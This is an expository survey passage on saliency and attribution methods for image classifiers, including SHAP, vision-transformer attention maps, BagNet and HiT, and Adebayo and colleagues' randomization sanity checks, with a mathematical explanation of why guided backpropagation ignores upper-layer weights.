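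A third approach searches for the most damaging deletion. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) gives each pixel a mask value m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and looks for the mask that minimizes

λ × (sum of 1 - m over all pixels) + probability of the class after deletion

The first term penalizes large deletions, with weight λ. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to find a small deletion that lowers the probability as much as possible.

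An advantage of these masks is that anyone can check them by editing the image. In a photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Deleting the spoon by hand lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than deleting the jar did, and the training photographs for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, deleting the back bumper, which another method had highlighted, raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

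But an unrestricted search can find deletions that fool the network. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of deleting the pole the network had recognized. To prevent this, the method computes the mask at low resolution, penalizes abrupt changes in it, and shifts it slightly at random during the search. These restrictions make the masks more credible, but the smooth shape of the finished mask is then partly the designers' choice.

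### Shapley values

When the effect of one image region depends on another, the designer of an attribution method has to choose how to divide their joint effect. Suppose a logit is 0 with regions A and B both removed, 2 with only A present, 0 with only B present, and 6 with both. Occlusion removes one region at a time from the full image, so it gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4. These scores add up to 10, although the logit is 6.

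Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They add the regions one at a time, record how much each one raises the output, and average over every possible order:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 4 |
| B, then A | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The scores of 4 and 2 add up to 6, as completeness requires. In general, for M regions,

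score of region i = sum over S of [|S|! × (M - |S| - 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) - v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in it, and v(S) is the output when only those regions are present. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. This is the rival to integrated gradients from the previous section.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods called SHAP on Shapley values. They considered all explanations that add a fixed amount for each feature present. They proved that, among these, only Shapley values satisfy completeness, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features.

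LIME's scores usually lack these properties because it weights the altered images by a rule of thumb. In the example, if LIME ignored the image with both regions removed, it would give A and B scores of 6 and 4, the same as occlusion. If it weighted all four images equally, it would give 4 and 2, but the fitted line would predict 5 for the intact image instead of 6. Lundberg and Lee derived the weighting that always produces Shapley values and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. For real photographs, Kernel SHAP has to approximate these values, since even 50 segments have more than a quadrillion combinations.

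Even with the theorem, the split is a reasonable convention rather than a discovery about the model. A and B together produce 4 more than the sum of what each produces alone, and Shapley values give each of them half of this. A reader who sees only "A 4, B 2" can't tell that B produces nothing without A.

### What replaces a removed region

The Shapley example assumed that a region could be absent. A convolutional network needs a number for every pixel, so each of these methods has to replace the removed region's pixels with other values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes such methods by what they put in place of a removed region, which output they record, and how they summarize the changes in that output.

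Grey or black patches can mislead a classifier, because they are unlike anything in the training photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a case in which ResNet-50, another standard photograph classifier, classified a picture of a flatworm with some regions removed as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". This happened whether the missing regions were the most important, the least important or random. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of holes, in which case a drop in the probability of "flatworm" would be little evidence of which part of the worm mattered. Researchers call this effect missingness bias.

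More natural replacements also have problems. Blurring a patch of snow leaves it white, so the output of a classifier that detects wolves by white backgrounds might hardly change. A program that fills the gap with realistic content may add more snow. SHAP in principle averages the output over all the values that the missing pixels could plausibly have, given the visible ones. This is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee's approximations treat the features as independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. Their uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent.

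*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews the remedies and finds drawbacks in each. Generated replacements are complicated and can introduce new artifacts. Training the model on images with missing regions takes a lot of computation and requires permission to change the model, and the explanation then applies to the changed version. Some newer architectures avoid much of the problem. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that transformers let regions be removed more naturally, because they take an image as a list of patches and can run on a shorter list.

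### Vision transformers and attention

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a classification token, from which it computes the logits after the last layer. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the classification token's weights can be displayed as a heatmap.

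An attention weight is only one factor in a patch's contribution. Suppose two patches have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values would raise a class's logit by 0.5 and 10 if each had a weight of 1. The first contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the second 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the patch with less attention contributes five times as much. If the second value's effect were -10 instead, the patch would lower the logit but have the same positive weight. The weights are also the same for every class. In later layers, each token already contains information from other patches, so attention to a token isn't attention to one place in the image.

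Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, conclude that attention maps offer "only partial and insufficient cues". They cite studies that found little or no insight in attention weights, but those studies examined language models. Attention rollout is a partial remedy that multiplies the weights of successive layers to track how patches mix. It still ignores the value vectors and which class is being explained.

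Layer-wise relevance propagation accounts for both, but its original rule assumes that each layer multiplies activations by fixed weights. Attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the image, so the rule doesn't determine how to divide relevance between them. In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended the method to attention by propagating relevance back to each attention weight and multiplying it by the gradient of the chosen class's logit. They then dropped negative results, averaged over the parallel attention operations in each layer, and combined the layers much as rollout does. A later version, AttnLRP, instead defines propagation rules for the attention operation itself.

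*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these maps by deleting each map's highest-scoring 30% of pixels and measuring how likely an image-captioning model's original caption remained. The scale runs from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the intact one, and better maps should produce lower scores. Raw attention scored 73.5, rollout 58.5 and AttnLRP 52.9. The paper's own method, which multiplies each attention weight by its value's direct effect on the output, scored 50.3. Deletion has the problems described above, and a captioning model isn't a classifier, but one would expect this order if the values matter as well as the weights.

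### Models that compute a sum

Other researchers have changed the classifier so that its logit is a sum of scores for places in the image. An early design, CAM (class activation mapping), averages each feature map in the last layer and feeds the averages into a linear classifier. The logit is then exactly the average of one score per position, and Grad-CAM gives the same map for such a network, apart from its ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues list a top-1 error of 33.4% for a VGG-16 rebuilt as a CAM network, compared with 30.4% for the original. However, each position in a CAM network's last layer depends on a large part of the photograph.

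BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge published in 2019, computes class logits separately for small, overlapping patches of an image, so a change to one part of the image can affect only the logits of the patches that contain it. It then classifies the image by averaging these logits, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, close to the 89.1% of the original VGG-16.

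B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, allow distant parts of the image to interact. For any one image, the network is equivalent to a linear function, and multiplying that function's coefficients by the pixel values gives contributions that add up to the logit. An ordinary ReLU network without biases also has this property, with gradient times input as the contributions. B-cos networks differ in using units that respond strongly only when their input lines up with their weights. This pushes the coefficients to resemble the patterns that the network detects, which makes the maps easier to read. The coefficients still change with the image, so a pixel's contribution does not predict what would happen if the pixel changed.

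Jeanneret and colleagues designed the Hindered Transformer (HiT) to keep image patches separate. Patch tokens in an ordinary vision transformer exchange information at every layer, but in HiT only the classification token collects information from them. HiT also never passes the classification token through the nonlinear steps that would mix what it has collected, so the final token is a sum with one term per patch per layer. Applying the linear classifier to each term gives that patch's contribution to the logit.

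The map still involves some conventions. HiT divides its constant terms equally among the patches. It also merges neighbouring tokens twice by averaging blocks of four, and splits each merged token's credit equally among the four. Merging raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.0% but made the maps coarser.

Both HiT and B-cos are less accurate than ordinary transformers of similar size. Jeanneret and colleagues give these percentages of ImageNet photographs classified correctly:

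| Model | Larger version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 (ordinary transformer) | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| DeiT (ordinary transformer) | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| HiT | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| B-cos | 74.4 | 69.2 |

The larger HiT makes about 50% more errors than the larger DeiT3. Results from one variant suggest that most of the lost accuracy comes from keeping the patches separate. When Jeanneret and colleagues let neighbouring patches mix in the merging steps of another small version, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same amount of training, but its contributions no longer belonged to separate patches.

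They also ran a model randomization test on HiT, replacing its weights with random numbers layer by layer from the output backwards. The correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 as soon as they randomized the final classifier, and stayed low after that. They took this as a sign that the map shows what the model uses, but the test is evidence only that the map depends on the weights. That dependence is to be expected, because the map is made of the terms that the model adds up.

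### Whether built-in contributions are more interpretable

Built-in contributions have a clear advantage over a map added afterwards, because they are steps in the calculation and can't misrepresent it as Grad-CAM did with the dead strip. Jeanneret and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice. They computed three maps for the same HiT network and, for each map, added regions back to a blank image in the order the map ranked them. The class's probability rose fastest with the built-in map (averaging 0.57 over the whole process, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout), so the added maps had missed some of what the network was using.

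Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they may not show what would change it. Suppose HiT gives two patches attention weights of 0.5 each, and their values are 4 and 2. The contributions are 2 and 1, and the output is 3. If blanking the second patch reduces its weight to zero, the first patch's weight rises to 1 and the output rises to 4. Removing the second patch therefore raises the output, even though its contribution was positive. BagNet doesn't have this problem, because a patch's score doesn't depend on patches that don't overlap it.

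The scores also remain unexplained. HiT's larger version has about 82 million parameters, nearly as many as an ordinary vision transformer, and a person cannot follow how they turn a patch into a 2 any better than how an ordinary network reaches its answer. Jeanneret and colleagues admit that their maps show where the evidence was but not which features were used. For the husky classifier, a high score for "wolf" on a patch of snow would be enough to reveal the fault, but a high score on the animal's head would not show whether the ears, the fur or the colour produced it.

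These models therefore support a narrower version of the comparative claim. A person who knows that BagNet averages separate patch scores can predict some of its behaviour, for instance that its output does not depend on how distant parts of an object are arranged. This makes BagNet more interpretable even by Sarpong and Commey's strict definition. But scoring patches separately, which makes the prediction possible, also prevents BagNet from using that arrangement as evidence.

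## The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues

A map that comes from a separate procedure may not depend on the classifier it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They motivated the tests with an edge detector, which marks where a picture's brightness changes sharply and needs no training data or classifier. Yet for three photographs, its output looked strikingly like some attribution maps for the classifier Inception v3, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

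This similarity can mislead a viewer. If a classifier labels a photograph "junco" (a small bird) and the map traces the bird, the viewer may conclude that the classifier recognized the bird by its outline. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias. An edge detector would trace the bird just as well, whatever label the classifier gave.

A map that resembles the output of an edge detector may still be informative, because classifiers use edges too. A better test is to change the classifier and see whether the map changes. The edge detector's output would stay the same, because it depends only on the picture.

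If a method gives the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map doesn't depend on anything the network learned, so it can't help an engineer find what the network learned wrongly. Adebayo and colleagues argue more generally that every method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't change its maps, and that a user can safely reject a method whose invariances conflict with what the task requires.

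Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. It would pass because its map would be completely different for every network, but its maps would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still not help with any practical task.

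The tests require only that the map change substantially. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* rejects the stricter requirement that the map for an untrained network contain no information at all as probably too strong, because even an untrained convolutional network extracts some information from an image. With random weights and only a linear classifier trained on top, such a network can classify about 4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

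### Randomizing the weights

The model randomization test compares a method's maps before and after random numbers replace some or all of the learned weights. Its main version, cascading randomization, works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers. Compute the map for the same image again and compare it with the original.
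3. Randomize the next layer down as well, leaving the layers above it random, and compare again. Continue until the whole network is random.

In the other version, independent randomization, the tester randomizes a single layer and leaves all the others trained, then repeats this for each layer. This can show how much the map depends on the lower layers, which a cascade can't do because the backward pass starts from scrambled values once the top layer is random.

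Adebayo and colleagues ran both versions on three kinds of network. The largest was a widely distributed copy of Inception v3, which had the right class among its top five predictions for 93.9% of ImageNet test photographs. They randomized its layers in 17 blocks. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected network 98.7%. The random weights came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at the extremes. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

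Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, along with SmoothGrad versions of some of these. An appendix adds DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and a method that learns a mask.

### Measuring the change

A viewer can compare two heatmaps by eye, but Adebayo and colleagues also wanted numbers. They used four measures, each of which gives 1 for identical maps:

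- Signed rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels, from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it.
- Absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the signs, so it compares only which pixels have large scores.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the maps patch by patch.
- The histogram-of-gradients measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the two records. It is therefore high when two maps contain the same outlines.

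They used the last two only for ImageNet, because both suit natural photographs better than small pictures of digits or clothes.

The choice between signed and absolute scores can change the result completely. Take the function f = 2a - b + 0.5c from the first section, at a = 3, b = 4 and c = 0, and suppose that random weights of -0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 replace the original ones. Gradient times input then gives these scores:

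| Feature | Value | Score with original weights | Score with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 6 | -0.9 |
| b | 4 | -4 | 3.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With signs, the order changes from a, c, b to b, c, a, an exact reversal, so the rank correlation is -1. Without signs, it changes from a, b, c to b, a, c, and the rank correlation is 0.5. The absolute maps agree partly because c has a value of 0 and so scores zero whatever the weights are. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black and have a value of 0, so the same effect occurs there. These figures are extreme because there are only three features. For a real image, the signed correlation would probably be near 0 instead of -1.

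Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise to find out how unrelated maps score on the measures. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, every measure was within 0.005 of zero. Pairs of noise maps also scored close to zero, at most 0.078, so a high score means that two maps have something in common.

The similarity score doesn't show where the common part comes from. Two maps of the same bird may both contain its outline, which noise lacks, only because both were made from the same photograph. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by pairs of unrelated noise maps, and the photograph still dominated both products. So any method that multiplies by pixel values can produce a score well above zero even if the two networks have nothing in common.

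### Results for the gradient and Grad-CAM

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascading randomization moved down the network, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that both methods pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* examines the published pictures for Inception v3 and adds SmoothGrad to the methods that pass, but notes that SmoothGrad's map of the bird came to look like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. A method can therefore pass while its maps for a randomized network still show what is in the photograph.

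Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. By SSIM alone it would have failed, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which fails the test. Adebayo and colleagues mention this similarity only in a note to the chart. One likely reason for it is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can agree in most small patches even when the bright area has moved. If so, SSIM is a poor measure for Grad-CAM, and the method's pass is still valid.

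### Results for guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worst. Adebayo and colleagues wrote that neither showed any change on any network or dataset, however much of the network they randomized. That claim was too strong for guided backpropagation. In a correction on the code page for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo explains that the method ignores the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers does distort the map. The map from a completely random network still looks a lot like the photograph.

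Even the corrected result is damaging, because the top layer's weights determine how much each learned pattern counts for or against each class. A map that stays the same when those weights are randomized can't explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "wolf". This fits the earlier observation by Smilkov and colleagues that guided backpropagation seemed to separate two classes in one photograph less well than other methods.

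The finding also holds for VGG-16. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) repeated the experiment on that network, treating the randomization as a realistic fault in which someone accidentally resets part of a model before using it. Maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet again changed little when the higher layers were reset, as did maps from several other methods that alter the backward pass, including some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. The next section explains why.

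In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues trained Inception v4, a later network of the same family, to predict children's ages in months from bone X-rays used in a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. They then made two guided backpropagation maps of one X-ray, one with the trained network and one with completely random weights, and found them "virtually indistinguishable". Both maps showed the bones clearly, so a doctor might reasonably take either as a sign that the network was using the right anatomy, even though the random network had learned nothing about bones or age.

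This example uses one X-ray and one method, and the comparison was made by eye. It illustrates the danger well but doesn't show how often such maps would mislead doctors.

The result for Guided Grad-CAM is less secure. Its maps should keep the crisp outlines of guided backpropagation, but different parts of the picture should be bright if the Grad-CAM part of the product changes. An anonymous reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) noticed that in the submitted draft, the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. In one case the Grad-CAM map was zero in a corner of the photograph but the product was not, which is impossible if the multiplication is correct. The reviews are on the paper's page at NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted it. The published paper kept the conclusion that Guided Grad-CAM fails.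 That may well be right, but this result deserves less weight than the one for guided backpropagation, which the follow-up confirmed.

### Results for methods that multiply by the input

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the Inception v3 maps after randomizing many blocks, and the maps also remained similar by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram-of-gradients measure. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The randomized networks gave large scores to many of the same pixels as the trained network, but the signs of those scores, which mark pixels as evidence for or against the class, often differed.

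By the signed measure, these two methods did no worse than the plain gradient, and the three curves for Inception v3 coincide. Anyone who concludes that the gradient passes but integrated gradients is doubtful is therefore relying on the absolute measures or on the pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a person who looks at such maps and ignores the signs can't tell a trained network from a random one with the same structure. This matters in practice because many published heatmaps show absolute values. They don't rule out either method, and their criticism is weaker than the one against guided backpropagation, because the scores themselves did change when the network was randomized.

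Independent randomization, in which Adebayo and colleagues randomized one layer at a time, gave similar results. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized, though the later correction about lower layers presumably applies here too. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the visible structure of the photograph.

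In an earlier, short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did not distinguish between signed and absolute scores. They measured only absolute rank correlation, averaged over 200 test images per dataset. They also made a broader claim, that attribution methods in general produce similar maps for networks with random and learned weights. Even the plain gradient did not clearly pass. Its rank correlation dropped at first but then fell remarkably little while they randomized the middle of the network.

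Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper in *A Note About*, arguing that the high correlations for integrated gradients came from ignoring the signs of the attributions and from black pixels in the images. A later section covers this dispute. Adebayo and colleagues' full paper added signed correlations and two more measures, and it narrowed the claim to particular methods. Some people still repeat the broader claim that saliency maps in general don't depend on the model, but the full paper doesn't support it.

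### Training on shuffled labels

The second test, the label randomization test, changes the data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues call it the data randomization test. The tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network on them. The tester then compares the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same method and the same images for both.

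A network can't learn any general rule from shuffled labels, but it can memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of its training images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The test therefore compares two fully trained networks, only one of which has learned how images relate to their classes. Adebayo and colleagues use CT scans as an example. If someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random, retrained a classifier on them, and got the same maps as before, the original maps had explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

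They ran this test only on the small networks, with digits and clothing. The results resemble those of the first test:

- Maps from the plain gradient and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially.
- Grad-CAM maps changed and became more disconnected.
- Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0 when the network had learned from shuffled labels.
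- Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in the signs of their scores, and the shape of the 0 remained clear.

Adebayo and colleagues thought that, for the last two methods, an analyst judging the maps by eye could mistake those of the memorizing network for legitimate ones.

This test is harder to interpret than the first. One NIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by it, because the features that help a network to classify an image may also help it to memorize the image. For example, a network that has memorized thousands of handwritten digits has to tell them apart, and the white strokes are the only marks in the picture. A faithful map for that network might then highlight the strokes too, so the visible 0 isn't necessarily a fault of the map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later made the related argument that the original tasks confound the results.

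The reviewer still expected some difference between the two networks' maps, which seems reasonable. A large change in this test is good evidence that a method responds to what the network learned. A small change is weaker evidence against the method than a small change in the model randomization test, where one network has learned nothing.

### How much change is enough

Neither test has a numerical threshold for passing. Adebayo and colleagues look for a substantial difference between maps, and later researchers have had to judge for themselves whether their results show one.

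*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the authors ran a randomization test on 100 ImageNet photographs. After they randomized every weight, the average correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions that the two maps selected shared only about 4% of their combined area. The authors conclude that the maps change substantially, and the small overlap supports this. But unrelated noise would give a correlation of about zero, so something in the maps probably still comes from the photograph alone.

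SplitLRP, one of the new methods in Zimmermann and Loho's 2026 paper, fails the test almost completely. When they replaced the weights in the last three layers of VGG16 with random ones, its maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a histogram-of-gradients similarity of about 0.99. They still kept the method. They treat the test as one diagnostic among several, partly because *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) had found that randomizing from the top leaves some of the network's activations partly unchanged.

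Models that add up their own evidence pass the test easily. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applied it to image classifiers whose logits are sums of terms for parts of an object and pairs of parts. The paper first randomized only the class prototypes, the learned patterns that stand for each class. Accuracy on photographs of birds fell from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the new and original contributions fell to zero. As with HiT, this dependence on the prototypes was to be expected.

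The test is now routine in evaluating explanation methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it as a standard measure of whether explanations reflect the model. Variants of the test include randomizing all the weights together, single layers, or successive layers starting from either end of the network.

Researchers have found the same kind of failure outside attribution maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard statistical analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper compares this with studies in which popular methods of analysing neural networks produced plausible findings for networks with random weights. These methods include probes, which are small models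 trained to read information from a network's activations, and searches for the circuits that carry out a task.

In a demonstration with 300 sentences from film reviews, the activations of a randomly initialized language model correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. The paper proposes a remedy that generalizes the idea of Adebayo and colleagues, in which researchers run the same analysis on a randomized network and report only the findings that go beyond what that network produces. The paper also calls this a weak test, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass it.

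### What the authors and reviewers left open

Adebayo and colleagues claim less for their results than some later summaries do. They hope the paper will be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They are firm that a method that fails their tests can't support tasks such as debugging, which require maps to be faithful to the model or to the way images relate to labels. But they allow that such a method might have other uses. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still depend on the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and so show what kinds of pattern the architecture favours before any training. They would use such a map only where knowing about the architecture is enough.

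They also acknowledge that their similarity measures only approximate what people see. They used several because there is no accepted formula for how similar two pictures look to a person. Before comparing maps, they rescaled each one to run from -1 to 1, which destroys the completeness of integrated gradients. They argue that this doesn't change how viewers perceive the maps, since the pictures don't usually show completeness anyway. This is a fair defence if the test is of how the maps look, but a weaker one if it is of the attribution scores.

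The three reviewers on the NIPS page liked the basic idea. Their objections were mostly about how much Adebayo and colleagues could conclude from it. One pointed out that the tests can identify bad methods but not good ones, and that designing new methods to pass them would not advance the field much. The same reviewer wanted "properties of the model" changed to "model parameters", because a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture.

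All three reviewers doubted the comparison with an edge detector. The first thought that the maps only somewhat resembled the detector's output, and that the differences might be exactly where the model's influence showed. The second found the resemblance unsurprising, since neural networks process edges, and asked for a simple correlation between edges and maps. The third discussed the paper's analysis of a tiny network with one convolutional layer, whose maps looked like edges. This reviewer wrote that such a network more or less is an edge detector, so a map full of edges might be correct.

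The third reviewer also thought the trouble with multiplying by the input came from treating black as special, which makes less sense for photographs than for digits. The reviewer saw this as the main reason to avoid such methods, and the test results as a side effect of it. After Adebayo and colleagues added more methods and some ImageNet results, the reviewer raised the paper's score to 8 but still wanted a thorough discussion of the label test.

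The first reviewer asked what conclusions users are supposed to draw from the maps, and whether the tests help to find methods that lead users to the right conclusions. The experiments can't show either of these things, because they compare maps with each other and involve no users.

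## Why some maps ignore the weights

Mathematical analyses explain most of these results, at least for simple networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) discard negative numbers during the backward pass, which removes most of the upper layers' influence. Methods that multiply by the pixel values copy the outline of the photograph into the map.

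### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a small, untrained convolutional network. It has N filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, and the total goes through a ReLU. The logit is a weighted sum of all these outputs. Every weight in the network is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero.

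Let y be one patch, wᵢ a filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects that filter's output at y to the logit. The gradient for the patch is the sum of vᵢ × wᵢ over the active filters, those with a positive output at y. Guided backpropagation sums the same terms but omits any with a negative vᵢ. DeconvNet sums the terms for all filters with a positive vᵢ, whether or not they are active.

Here is an example with six filters and a patch of two pixels, y = (3, 1):

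| Filter | Total at y | vᵢ | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 5 | -1 | (-1, -2) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | -1 | (-2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (-3, 1) | -8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (-3, 1) |
| (-1, -3) | -6 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | (0, -1) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch, while the other two sums look nothing like it. For another class whose weights vᵢ have the opposite signs, the gradient flips to (0, 1), but guided backpropagation gives (3, 2), which is still close to the patch.

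These numbers are chosen to come out neatly, but the same thing happens on average with many random filters. An active filter has a positive total at y, so it points at least slightly towards y. Split each active filter into a part along y and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they cancel in a large sum. The parts along y are all positive, so they add up. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and |y| the length of the patch, the average filter, counting inactive ones as zero, is c/√(2π) × y/|y|. The weights vᵢ also average c/√(2π) once zeros replace the negative ones. Multiplying the two averages and adding over N filters gives

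guided backpropagation map for the patch ≈ N × c²/(2π) × y/|y|

This formula does not depend on the class. Putting every patch back in its place gives only an approximate copy of the image, because dividing by |y| gives a faint patch the same strength as a vivid one. Nie and colleagues assume all patches have about the same length.

The gradient keeps the signs of the weights vᵢ, which average zero, so the positive and negative terms cancel and leave only random noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this network because it adds up filters whether or not they were active, and these filters average zero.

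The copy is clear only if there are many filters compared with the number of values in a patch. A 3-by-3 colour patch has 27 values, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their test on a photograph of a tabby cat, with 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. Guided backpropagation also produced noise in a fully connected network, where each of 4,096 hidden units was connected to the whole photograph. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a much smaller photograph, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The crisp maps therefore depend on the small filters of convolutional networks as well as on the backward rule.

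DeconvNet does the same only if the network has max-pooling. The backward pass then returns the signal only to the position of the largest output in each pooling window. That output is usually positive, which means the filter was active there, so pooling excludes most inactive filters, such as (-3, 1) in the table. DeconvNet then gives nearly the same sum as guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to their random network, the cat appeared in the DeconvNet map too. Sometimes every output in a pooling window is zero, and the signal goes to an inactive filter anyway. This may explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

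### How far this applies to trained networks

Adding more random layers changes little, because the signal that reaches the lowest layer is still a sum of many random terms centred on zero. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the input photograph in fine detail.

Training changes the result because the filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer of a trained network detect edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and drops out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

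They also tested which layers matter by mixing trained and random weights in VGG-16. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers above them made almost no difference to the map. But randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred it. This agrees with Adebayo's later correction that the lower layers do affect guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomized.

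So the weights that guided backpropagation ignores are mainly those in the upper layers. Nie and colleagues conclude that its maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, which seems too strong for a trained network. A map that leaves out the background shows which patches activated the convolutional layers, though not which class those patches counted towards.

Their argument that the maps are the same for every class is also weaker for trained networks. They compared histograms of the weights leading into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, found them very similar, and inferred that every unit in the layer would give nearly the same map. But two units can have similar histograms with the large weights in different places, so the argument is an approximation rather than a proof.

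The experiments support the conclusion better. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with guided backpropagation or DeconvNet than with the gradient. Nie and colleagues also very slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the other two hardly changed.

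### Multiplying non-negative matrices

Some versions of LRP have a similar fault for a different reason. Instead of dividing a unit's relevance among all the units that feed it, they divide it only among those that made a positive contribution:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (positive part of aᵢ × wᵢⱼ) / (sum of the positive parts for j) × relevance of j

This is called the z⁺ rule. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, use it as well.

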